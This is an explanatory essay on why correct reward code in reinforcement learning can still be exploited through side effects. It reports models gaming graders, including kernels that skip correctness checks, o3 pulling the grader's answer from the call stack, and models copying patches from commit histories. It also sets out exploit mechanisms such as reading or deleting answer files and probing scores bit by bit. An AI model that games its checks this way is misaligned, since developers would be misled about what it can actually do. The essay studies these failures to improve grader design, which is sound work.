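# Correct rewards when a model can exploit the side effects of its own grading

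## How a model is rewarded, and the claim that correct code makes this safe

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. ChatGPT made one version of this well known, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, supplies the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers now often use an ordinary program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the submitted code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Lecture 3*, on the website of Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject, describes reinforcement learning as the "load-bearing step" in training the most capable models, and adds that the algorithms are the same wherever the reward comes from.

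A program that computes a score also writes files, fills memory and takes a measurable amount of time to run. If the model can observe these side effects, or change something the program depends on, it may collect reward without doing the task, even if the program returns exactly the specified score. Correct reward code therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe to train on.

### One training step

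A model's policy, which training adjusts, is how it chooses its next action given what it has seen so far. A trajectory is everything that happens in one attempt, from the first observation to the recorded score. The grader (also called a verifier or scorer in papers) is whatever turns the attempt into a score.

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, gives the step in its plainest form. The training system draws a question and the model writes several candidate answers to it. The grader returns 1 for each answer that it judges correct and 0 for the rest. Then comes the update, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces to one line:

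$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. For a language model, an action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word). Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient term makes that action more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a number for how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely when $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely when $\Psi_t$ is negative.

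In practice $\Psi_t$ is usually a comparison. One common method takes the score of an attempt and subtracts the average score of the other attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. Each passing attempt gets $1 - 1/7 = 6/7$, and each failing attempt gets $0 - 2/7 = -2/7$. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Lambert also points out that methods of this kind give the same credit to every token of an attempt, whether or not it affected the result. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used alternative, trains an extra network to estimate a separate value for each token.

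Nothing in the formula refers to the task. The grader's verdict enters only as a number, so a 1 changes the parameters by the same amount whether or not the grader gave it for the right reason.

### A grader for a sorting routine

Suppose the developers want a model that can write sorting routines. Their grader draws 20 secret lists of numbers, sorts each one, and saves the answers in a temporary file. It then runs the model's submission on the same machine, passes it the 20 lists, and compares the outputs with the answers. The grader returns 1 if all 20 match and 0 otherwise.

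One submission sorts the lists and scores 1. Another finds the answers in the machine's temporary files and prints them in order. Its 20 outputs also match, so it scores 1 too, though it contains no sorting procedure and would fail on any computer without the answer file. If these were the two passing attempts among the eight above, each would get 6/7, and the update would make both more likely.

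It is hard to find a bug here in the ordinary sense, because the developers wanted a program that returns 1 when the outputs match, and the outputs did match.

### Four things that "the reward" can mean

Whether the reward in this example was right depends on what "reward" means. It may mean the intended objective, which is what the developers want the model to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, they want the model to write a routine that sorts any list it receives.

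It may also mean a mathematical function. Write $f$ for the submission and $x_1, \dots, x_{20}$ for the lists:

$$R(f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x_i) = \mathrm{sort}(x_i) \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, 20 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is already narrower than what the developers intended, since it covers only 20 lists and they care about all lists. It also treats the submission as a pure function from lists to lists, with no files, clocks or user accounts.

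The reward function is a formula, and a program implements it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the implemented reward function as typically "a computer program running on a nearby computer", and the word "nearby" is important here. Proofs about the formula do not automatically carry over to the program, because the program has properties that the formula lacks, such as a temporary file.

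Finally, the word can mean the delivered reward, which is the number that reaches the update, however it was produced. Everitt and colleagues call this the observed reward and contrast it with the intended reward. It usually equals the program's output, but a crash, a logging fault or a submission that overwrites the recorded result can change the number.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) similarly distinguishes a hidden "clean" reward from the reward that training receives, and models the grader as a channel that flips one into the other with fixed probabilities. This reasonably describes a careless checker, but it fits the sorting grader badly. A submission that reads the file gets an undeserved 1 every time rather than by chance, so a policy can learn to read the file.

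In the file-reading case, the outputs satisfy the formula, the program computes the formula correctly, and the update uses the value the program returned. The only failure is that the outputs don't meet the intended objective. An engineer won't find this failure by checking the program against the formula, or the training log against the program, because both match.

### Where the term "reward hacking" comes from

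The usual name for this kind of failure goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley that set out five practical problems in preventing accidents with learning systems. Reward hacking was one of them. They used the term for cases where the objective that a designer writes down has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their recurring example was an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. (Their list also includes "negative side effects", by which they meant damage that the agent does on the way to its goal, such as knocking over a vase. The temporary file is a side effect of the grader, which is a different matter.)

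Their discussion of reward hacking opened with a case closer to the sorting grader. An agent finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a flaw that lets data overwrite the memory next to the space reserved for it, and uses it to get a very high score. For the agent, they wrote, this is simply how the environment works. They later added that a reward, even one as abstract as the score in a board game, "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent able to act broadly enough could reach that place. They thought it useful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard to choose, including goals that the agent can only partly observe and systems too complicated to be free of flaws. They preferred this to a reply they anticipated, that each bad objective may be just one designer's mistake and the remedy is to be more competent.

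The 2016 term covered both the robot with closed eyes and the agent that corrupts its own scoring program. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, still grouped the two under one goal, agents that do not "introduce or exploit errors in the reward function". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separated them. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a misspecified reward function that gives high reward to some undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The paper lists four places where this might happen: the feedback that trains a learned reward function, the observations that the function takes in, the code, and the machine register that holds the result.

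Leike and colleagues distinguished gaming from tampering because the remedies differ. A more accurate reward function addresses gaming but may do nothing against tampering, which requires developers to protect the software and hardware instead. They did not see tampering as a pressing problem, calling the existing examples somewhat contrived, and thought much would depend on how well people followed good software practice. Everitt and colleagues later built formal models of tampering. By the time *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) appeared, there were recorded cases of language models overwriting tests and replacing scoring functions while the grader ran.

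The file-reading submission does not fit neatly into either gaming or tampering. It leaves the answers, the comparison and the score as the grader made them, and the formula is not obviously misspecified, since matching 20 unseen lists is a sensible test of a sorting routine. But secret information reached the submission by a route that nobody intended. A routine that works only for lists of the length that the grader happens to draw would clearly be gaming. If the grader read its answers back from the file before comparing, a submission that first replaced them with its own outputs would clearly be tampering.

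Usage of the term "reward hacking" has changed since. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines it as a policy raising its trained reward while the true objective falls. That is easier to measure than whether a model violated the spirit of what the designer intended, but it misses the case of a model that could never sort and learns to read the file. The model's reward rises, but the true objective doesn't fall because the model had no sorting ability to lose.

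### The argument from correct code

Confidence in program graders is easy to find in the technical literature. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), in its background section, describes the rewards from deterministic checkers such as unit tests as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", and credits these properties for strong results in reasoning and code generation. The paper draws no conclusion about safety from this. But the thought is a natural starting point for someone who wants to, and with its steps written out the argument runs:

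1. The reward code is correct.
2. Correct code gives high reward only to intended behaviour.
3. Training reinforces only what earns reward.
4. A model trained in this way is safe.

If the first three hold, training strengthens only intended behaviour. The fourth is a further assumption that a model with that training history will behave well wherever people use it, although it looks like a conclusion from the other three.

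The first doubt about Premise 1 is what "correct" means. A program is correct relative to a specification, which states what the program must do, and the sorting grader satisfies the obvious specification. But if the specification should also have required that no submission be able to read the answers, the grader was never correct, and the premise is false of a program that most reviewers would have passed. Once developers have chosen a specification, they still have to show that a real grader meets it, including its libraries, operating system and network. Amodei and colleagues expected this to get harder over time, because a workable hack is more likely to exist as agents and the strategies open to them become more complex.

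The weight of premise 2 rests on the word "only", and the doubt concerns the gap between what a grader accepts and what its authors want. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put this gap into symbols. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $R(x,y) = 1$ if the grader accepts the response, and $c(x,y) = 1$ if the response is in fact correct. They assume that the grader accepts every correct response, and they call a response with $R = 1$ and $c = 0$ a hack. If the policy produces correct responses with probability $p_G$ and hacks with probability $p_H$, the quantity that training maximises is

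$$J_R = p_G + p_H.$$

A policy that solves the task 60% of the time and never hacks has $J_R = 0.6$. A policy that solves it 10% of the time and hacks another 50% of the time has the same $J_R$, so the objective does not distinguish between them. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that $p_H$ is zero for every policy that training could reach. Whether that is true depends on the grader, the machine and the model together, so reading the grader's code is not enough to establish it.

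Doubts about premise 3 concern the learning process rather than the grader. Suppose a submission sorts properly, but the model first listed the contents of the temporary directory. If the training method gives every token the same credit, the update makes the listing more likely along with the sorting. Over many attempts, the credit for steps unrelated to the score should roughly cancel, because those steps also appear in failures. Steps that tend to accompany success keep their credit even if they contributed nothing. It is also unclear exactly what training strengthens. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", so a reward for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever internal routines recognise rubbish and seek it out. On that view, the update changes the computation behind the scored behaviour, and different computations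 can produce the same sorted lists.

The doubt about premise 4 concerns generalisation, which is how a trained model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, argue that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal even when its specification was right, if the wrong goal and the right one led to the same behaviour during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with a game in which the agent receives reward if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level, which was nearly the same thing in training. A sorting model could go wrong in the same way. If the developers deleted the temporary file, only real sorting would score 1 during training. The model might learn to sort, or it might learn to produce whatever the check accepts and sort only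 because it had no easier way to do that. The two would look alike until someone ran the model on a machine where it could get at the answers.

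## What it means for reward code to be correct

Because a program is correct only relative to a specification, the same program can be correct by one specification and incorrect by another. Computer scientists usually write a specification in two parts. The precondition describes the states in which the program may start, and the postcondition describes the states in which it may end. In the notation that is now standard, a variant of the one that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969,

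$$\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}$$

means that whenever program $C$ starts in a state satisfying $P$ and then finishes, the final state satisfies $Q$. For the sorting grader, $P$ might require that the submission is a program the machine can run. $Q$ requires a score of 1 exactly when all 20 outputs match the sorted lists, and 0 otherwise.

The words "and then finishes" make this partial correctness. If a submission loops forever, the grader waits forever and never returns a wrong score, so it is partially correct. Total correctness adds that the program always finishes. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, write $p \Downarrow Q$ for this property, meaning that $p$ finishes in a state satisfying $Q$ no matter how the choices left open by the language are made. The sorting grader needs a time limit to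 be totally correct. With that limit, a correct but slow routine scores 0, so $Q$ must also change to "match within ten seconds".

Suppose they have done that, and the submission that reads the answer file arrives. Its 20 outputs match in time, so $Q$ requires a score of 1, and the grader returns 1. A grader that detected the trick and returned 0 would be incorrect, because functional correctness means that a program returns the specified output for every permitted input.

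$Q$ also doesn't mention the file, so a grader can satisfy it whether it keeps its answers on another machine or leaves them in a shared temporary directory. The standard way to restrict side effects is a frame condition, which lists what a program must leave unchanged. Without one, a routine that sorts a list and then erases the disk meets any specification that covers only the list.

A frame condition for the grader might require every file except the score log to be the same at the end as at the start. This rules out a grader that writes the answers to a file and never deletes it. It doesn't rule out one that deletes the file as its last step, after the submission has read it, because the condition only compares the files at the start and the end.

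### Correct compilers that leave passwords in memory

Compiler researchers have studied the same problem in more detail. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and rewrites the program to make it faster. Such a rewrite, called an optimisation, is correct if the new program computes the same results as the old one. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), found that several standard optimisations that researchers had proved correct could remove a protection the programmer had written. They called this the correctness-security gap.

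One of their examples is a function that reads a password into memory, computes a hash from it (a short fingerprint), overwrites the password with zeros and returns the hash. The programmer overwrites the password because a flaw elsewhere in the application might let an attacker read old memory. But the compiler looks for "dead stores", assignments whose values the program never reads. Nothing reads the zeros, so the compiler deletes the instruction that writes them.

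The function still returns the right hash for every password, so the deletion is correct. But the password stays in memory because, as Deng and Namjoshi explain in *Securing A Compiler Transformation* (2016), compilers usually implement a function's return by moving a pointer, without erasing the function's local data.

D'Silva and colleagues traced the problem to the idealised computer used in correctness proofs. It is based on the language standard, and its state consists of the program's variables, its stack of function calls and its allocated memory. On this computer, local variables cease to exist when a function returns, so the proofs can't rule out a password being left behind in the real machine. Language standards often don't specify running time or power consumption either. If a programmer gives two branches the same amount of arithmetic so that timing reveals nothing, a correct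 optimisation can make one of them faster.

D'Silva and colleagues defined an observer by which states it can see and what it sees in them. Two programs are equivalent for that observer if each can produce every sequence of observations that the other can. Consider a function that stores $a+1$ in a local variable $x$, never uses $x$, and then returns $a+1$. The optimised version drops $x$. An observer who sees only arguments and return values can't tell the versions apart, but one who also sees leftover memory can, because only the original leaves $x$ behind. The same proof method gives a different verdict for each observer. D'Silva and colleagues noted that researchers who prove compilers correct typically leave the choice of observer implicit.

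The sorting grader has a similar gap between the reward formula, which has no file system, and the program that implements it. In the compiler case, somebody had written a protection and the compiler removed it, whereas the grader never had one. But the compiler result applies directly to developers who try to add one. Suppose they rewrite the grader in C so that it keeps only a hash of each answer for the later comparison, and zeroes the answers in memory before running the submission in the same process. An optimising compiler could delete the zeroing, which would leave the answers in memory for the submission to read, even though the grader would still score every submission correctly.

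### Why a leak is harder to check for than a wrong result

It would help to be able to compare a program before and after optimisation and check whether the optimisation had opened a leak. Deng and Namjoshi worked out how hard that check is. They divided a program's inputs into secret and public. A program leaks if, for some secret values $a$ and $b$ and some public value $c$, the runs on $(a,c)$ and $(b,c)$ give different outputs, or both finish and leave different values in variables an observer can see. An optimisation is correct if it preserves the outputs on every input. It is secure if every triple $(a,b,c)$ that leaks in the new program already leaked in the old one.

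The removal of dead stores is easy to check for correctness. Given the programs before and after the removal and a list of the deleted assignments, a checker confirms that nothing else changed, then repeats the analysis that shows the deleted values have no later use. This takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size.

The security check is undecidable for programs in general, which means that no algorithm can always stop with the right answer. Even for finite-state programs, whose variables can take only finitely many values, the check is PSPACE-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's size, however long it takes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

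The proof is short. Take any program $M$ that has no inputs or outputs, a secret input $h$, and a variable $l$ that an observer can read at the end. Compare these two programs:

- Original: run $M$; set $l$ to $h$; set $l$ to false.
- Optimised: run $M$; set $l$ to $h$.

The last assignment in the original is a dead store, so deleting it is correct. If $M$ finishes, the optimised program leaves the secret in $l$ and the original doesn't, so the deletion adds a leak. If $M$ runs forever, neither program reaches the secret and there is no leak. An algorithm that could always decide whether the deletion was secure could therefore decide whether any $M$ finishes. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve for every program. Algorithms can solve both problems for finite-state programs, but both are PSPACE-complete.

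A reviewer who confirms that a change to a grader leaves all the scores the same hasn't shown that the change is safe, which is generally harder to check. But these are worst-case results about arbitrary programs, and they don't rule out proving that a particular simple grader is safe. Deng and Namjoshi avoid the difficulty with a version of the optimisation that tracks which variables might hold secrets and deletes a store only when it can establish that the deletion adds no leak. It runs in polynomial time but keeps some stores that it could safely have removed.

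Their guarantee is also relative, since it ensures only that the new program leaks nothing the old one didn't, and it doesn't account for how much each program leaks. If the old program exposed the last four digits of a credit card number and the new one exposes the whole number, the change still counts as secure.

### Is a grader that leaks simply incorrect?

One objection is that this is only a dispute about the word "correct", because reward code has a bug if a model can exploit one of its side effects, and code with a bug shouldn't be called correct. D'Silva and colleagues report that compiler developers have had the same argument, in long mailing list exchanges about whether it is a compiler bug to delete an instruction that erases a password. In one bug report, a developer of GCC, a widely used compiler, answered that GCC tries to preserve only what the international standard for C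 specifies.

Nothing in the definition of correctness stops the objector from asking for more. Conoly and colleagues show how to do it within an ordinary postcondition. They add a leakage trace to the program's state, which is a record of what an observer might learn while the program runs, and then write requirements about the trace. Suppose a program $p$ reads a username $u$ and a passphrase $s$, and may leak the first but not the second. With $t$ for the log of inputs and $k$ for the leakage trace, the specification is

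$$\exists f.\;\; p \Downarrow \{(t,k) \mid \exists u,s.\; t = [\mathrm{IN}\,u;\ \mathrm{IN}\,s] \,\wedge\, k = f(u)\}.$$

A single function $f$ must predict the whole trace from the username alone, whatever the passphrase is. The order of the quantifiers is essential because if we could choose a new $f$ for each passphrase, we could choose the constant function that returns that passphrase, and a program that leaked the passphrase would pass.

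The objector can define correctness to include side effects, but must then decide which ones go into $k$. Conoly and colleagues record the memory addresses that the program reads and writes and the direction it takes at each branch, but not the values in memory. Their theorems extend only to machine code, and they leave the processor for later work. The sorting grader would need a different list, beginning with the files that a submission can open.

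The developers would also have to decide what counts as secret. The grader gives the submission the 20 lists, and the lists determine the answers. If the developers reused the username condition with the lists in place of the username, the answer file would pass, because $f$ could be the sorting function. They would have to treat the saved answers as a separate input and require that swapping them for other values changes nothing the submission can observe. Security researchers call this kind of requirement noninterference.

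*Non-interference Preserving Optimising Compilation* (Rosemann, Hack and Garg, 2025) gives a small program in which the same optimisation passes or fails depending on the observer. The program branches on a secret, and in both branches it writes 1 and then 2 to a public variable $X$. If the secret is true, the program uses only the 2, so the compiler deletes the first write. If the secret is false, it uses the 1 before writing the 2, so the compiler deletes the second write.

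| What the observer sees | Secret is true | Secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| Values written, before optimisation | 1, then 2 | 1, then 2 |
| Values written, after optimisation | 2 | 1 |
| Only the variable's name, before optimisation | $X$, $X$ | $X$, $X$ |
| Only the variable's name, after optimisation | $X$ | $X$ |

The optimised program reveals the secret to an observer who sees the values, but neither version reveals anything to an observer who sees only which variable the program writes to.

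Rosemann and colleagues then built a general method around this dependence. Their framework, NIFTY, takes an optimisation and a leakage model, which specifies what the observer can see. It optimises the code in each secret-dependent branch, then checks whether the changes to the leakage match where the branches rejoin. If they don't, it undoes the optimisation in that section. Their theorem covers any leakage model a user supplies, provided that the original program satisfies a somewhat strengthened form of noninterference and the optimisation changes the leakage as its description states.

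This is good evidence that a compiler can preserve security as well as results, relative to a stated leakage model. The work is not yet a usable tool, because the language in the paper has only assignments, conditionals and loops, and an explicit model of timing is left for future work. According to the abstract, the results are formally verified in a proof assistant, but according to the data availability statement, some of the proofs about NIFTY, and those for the case studies, are incomplete.

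The dispute over what "correct" means matters for the argument from correct code because the word appears in its first two premises. If "correct" has its ordinary sense, developers can often gather good evidence for premise 1 by testing the scores. But premise 2 is false, since the correct sorting grader gives full reward to a submission that can't sort. If the specification includes a leakage model, premise 2 becomes more plausible, but testing the scores no longer provides much support for premise 1. The argument looks convincing only if "correct" has the weaker sense in premise 1 and the stronger sense in premise 2.

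### How often graders fail the ordinary standard

Graders often fail to meet even the ordinary standard. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that test whether models can fix real software. Each task gives the model a codebase and a description of a problem, and the grader runs hidden tests on the model's change, or patch. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once someone fixes the problem. Others, called regression tests, pass on the original code and must still pass afterwards, which makes them a practical, partial form of frame condition.

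SWE-bench graders usually report correctly whether a patch passed the tests. It is harder to meet the specification that they accept a patch if and only if it solves the problem in the description. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" if it meets the requirement. They also mention an early experiment on repairing the interpreter for the programming language PHP, in which the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests.

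SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that software engineers selected in 2024 after three experts reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of them, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject working solutions, although the body of the page counts flaws in "test design and/or problem description". In 35.5% of the sample, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation. The tests for one task imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the sample, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

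The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 if no other task is flawed. Because the sample consisted of tasks that a model kept failing, the audit was more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too easy to pass.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the counts miss any broken tasks among them.

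Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked every task in both sets for tests that are too strict. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged only if both found that some reasonable fix would fail. They flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public Pro tasks. On tasks with known answers, the method had caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified. When they regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% passed. Some of those patches may be wrong, since loosening a test can let bad patches through. When they forced the same loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

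In the previous section's formula for hacks, Moya and colleagues assumed that the grader accepts every correct response. *SWE-ABS* (2026) makes a similar assumption about SWE-bench when it calls passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. The audits show that the tests often reject some correct patches.

For reward hacking, though, wrong acceptances matter more directly, and estimates vary with what the researchers counted. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites a finding that agents can pass 5.3% of Verified tasks without fixing the problem. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed Verified's tests were wrong. The highest figure comes from *SWE-ABS*. Aggarwal and Hu report that its stronger tests rejected about 20% of the accepted patches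 from the 30 best submissions. Wu and colleagues caution that extra tests can also reject valid alternatives, so the 20% may include some good patches.

These benchmarks grade models to compare them rather than train them, so none of the figures is an error rate for training rewards. But a training grader that runs hidden tests works the same way, and the people who write it have the same difficulty turning a description into tests.

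Tests that are too strict can also favor models that have seen leaked information. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A model without that memory could have fixed the problem and still failed the tests.

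The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of past changes. Better tests would not have prevented this problem, because a copied patch does fix the software and a functionally correct grader has to accept it.

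## Side effects a model can observe and side effects it can cause

The models that copied solutions from commit histories took information from their environment without affecting the grader. A model can also act on its grader. "Side effect" can therefore mean something a model observes or something it causes.

### What the grader does and what the model does

The sorting grader's temporary file is a side effect of the grader, whereas the vase that a robot knocks over on the way to its goal is a side effect of the agent's own actions. Amodei and colleagues traced the second kind to objectives that cover one aspect of a large environment and implicitly give no weight to the rest. The broken vase is an unpriced effect, meaning that it neither raises nor lowers the reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase but can't list everything else the robot might damage.

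Both meanings of "side effect" apply when a submission affects the grader in a way the reward formula doesn't account for. Suppose the sorting grader saves its 20 answers to a file in a shared temporary directory and reads them back before comparing. A submission keeps its own working files in the same directory and deletes everything there when it finishes, including the answer file. The reward formula has no penalty for deleting other programs' files. If the grader treats a missing file as an empty list and returns 1 unless it finds a mismatch, it will return 1 whatever the submission printed.

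The robot gets the same reward whether the vase stands or falls, so it has no incentive to seek out vases. The sorting formula doesn't depend on the answer file either, but the delivered reward does, so training favours policies that delete the file.

This grader may even be correct according to its specification. Its precondition can require that the file holds all 20 answers when the comparison begins. Deleting the file makes the precondition false, and a specification $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ doesn't restrict what $C$ does if $P$ is false when it starts. A developer can fix this case by checking that the file exists. But a correctness proof for a real grader always assumes something about the machine, and a model that can act on the machine has some control over whether that assumption holds.

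### Leaks and tampering

A leak occurs when information from the grader reaches the model by an unintended route. Tampering occurs when the model influences the grader, its inputs or its recorded score by such a route. For example, a model exploits a leak if it reads the answer file and tampers if it deletes the file.

A defence against tampering may not prevent leaks. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for changing its environment. The simplest penalty measures the distance between the present state and the starting state, but an agent with that penalty would also resist changes it hadn't caused. A better version compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had been passive. Either penalty could count a deleted answer file as a change, but wouldn't penalise a submission that only read the file, because reading doesn't change the contents.

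"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising an agent's potential influence. One measure of this is empowerment, the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions could carry into the future state of the world. But a button controlling the electricity supply to a million houses would count as only one bit, since the agent either presses it or doesn't. The measure would also understate an agent's influence over a pass-or-fail score, because changing a recorded 0 to a 1 takes only one bit but decides the whole reward.

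Both definitions depend on what the developers intended. NIST, the US standards agency, also relies on intent in its guidance on AI evaluations. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. NIST is concerned with whether an evaluation measures what it should, but its definition also suits training rewards, because the update uses the score regardless of what the model understood. Intent can be vague, though, and some of the cases below are exploits only because of what the testers intended.

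### Noninterference, and why the score breaks it

Noninterference gives an exact meaning to "nothing leaks". Let $s$ be the grader's secret, let $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be the actions that the model takes, and let $V(s,a)$ be everything the model observes while taking them. The grader satisfies noninterference towards the model if

$$V(s,a) = V(s',a) \quad \text{for all secrets } s, s' \text{ and all action sequences } a.$$

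The actions have to be the same on both sides because a model that acts differently will see different things for reasons unrelated to the secret. If the condition holds, the secret can't affect the model's behaviour during the attempt. Before its first action, the model has the same view under either secret, so it chooses that action with the same probabilities. Whichever action it takes, its next view is also the same under either secret, and this continues until the attempt ends. The model therefore can't name the secret any better than by guessing blindly.

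The sorting grader fails the test because a submission that opened the file of saved answers would read different numbers if those answers were different. Keeping the answers on another machine stops a submission from reading them that way.

But a model that sees its score can learn about the secret from the score itself, however carefully the files are handled. Suppose the secret is the correct answer $s$, and the model submits $s$ and scores 1. If the secret had been $s'$, the same submission would have scored 0, so the two views differ. A score satisfies noninterference only if it is the same whatever the correct answer is, which makes it useless as a reward.

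During training, developers often hide the score from the model while it makes an attempt, so the condition can hold within a single attempt. But the update still uses the score to change the model's parameters, so later attempts come from a policy that depends on the secret.

Graders differ greatly in how much their scores reveal about the hidden answer. Suppose the answer is a string of 20 bits and the model can submit as many guesses as it likes. With pass-or-fail scoring, each failure rules out one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ candidates, so the model may need up to $2^{20}$ guesses, and needs about half that many on average.

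Now suppose the score is the number of correct bits. The model submits 20 zeros, and the score is the number of zeros in the answer. It then submits the same string with only the first bit changed to 1. The first bit of the answer is 1 if the score goes up and 0 if it goes down. The model repeats this for each bit up to the nineteenth and works out the last bit from the number of zeros, so it learns the whole answer in 20 submissions.

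With a four-bit answer of 1011, the probes go like this:

| Submission | Correct bits | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | The answer contains one zero |
| 1000 | 2 | The first bit is 1 |
| 0100 | 0 | The second bit is 0 |
| 0010 | 2 | The third bit is 1, so the fourth is also 1 |

Both graders are functionally correct, since one returns whether the answer matches and the other returns how many bits match. Developers have a good reason to prefer the count, because it rewards close attempts even when none of them passes. But the model can also learn the stored answer from the count instead of learning a method for finding it. A grader that reports the fraction of hidden tests passed has the same problem if the model can resubmit against the same tests, because the model can change one output at a time and watch the score.

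A more realistic requirement is that the model learn nothing beyond what its scores reveal. If two secrets would give the same scores for the same actions, the model's view should be the same under both. The sorting grader with the answer file also fails this weaker test. A submission that opens the file and prints nothing always scores 0, but what it reads depends on the answers. The bit-counting grader passes, but a model can still recover the secret in 20 probes, so developers have to consider separately how much the score itself reveals.

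### Three recorded cases

The clearest recorded cases come from the narrow programming task of writing kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and performs an operation such as multiplying matrices. The grader usually compares the kernel's output with that of a trusted implementation, often one from the PyTorch library, and measures how long the kernel takes. None of the three cases below was a reinforcement-learning run, so they show what such graders fail to catch but give only indirect evidence of what training with those graders would produce.

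In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write fast kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. According to *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the system asked several models for candidate kernels, tested them, and included up to five correct ones as examples in the next request, ordered from slowest to fastest. An outside user who tested the published kernels discovered that the system had found what the paper calls a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The paper says this happened in "a small percentage of cases". The company's statement at the time, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), was less reassuring and referred to "a number of cases".

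Sakana's paper doesn't explain the mechanism, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit that may be similar. Sakana used the KernelBench benchmark, whose evaluation code runs the trusted implementation and leaves the result in GPU memory. The code then runs the submitted kernel and reads the kernel's output from the same region. A kernel that does nothing leaves the trusted result in place, so the grader compares the right answer with itself. Halfacree also reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

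In the exploit that Stanford describes, the trusted result and the comparison are both correct, but the grader doesn't verify that the submitted kernel wrote the numbers being compared. This is an unusual leak because the kernel never reads the answer, which is already in the place where the kernel's own output should go.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents how OpenAI's o3 model took the correct answer from its grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had asked o3 to write a fast kernel. The grader computed the correct answer before calling o3's function. The function searched back through the call stack, which records the functions currently running and the values they hold, until it found the grader's answer and returned it.

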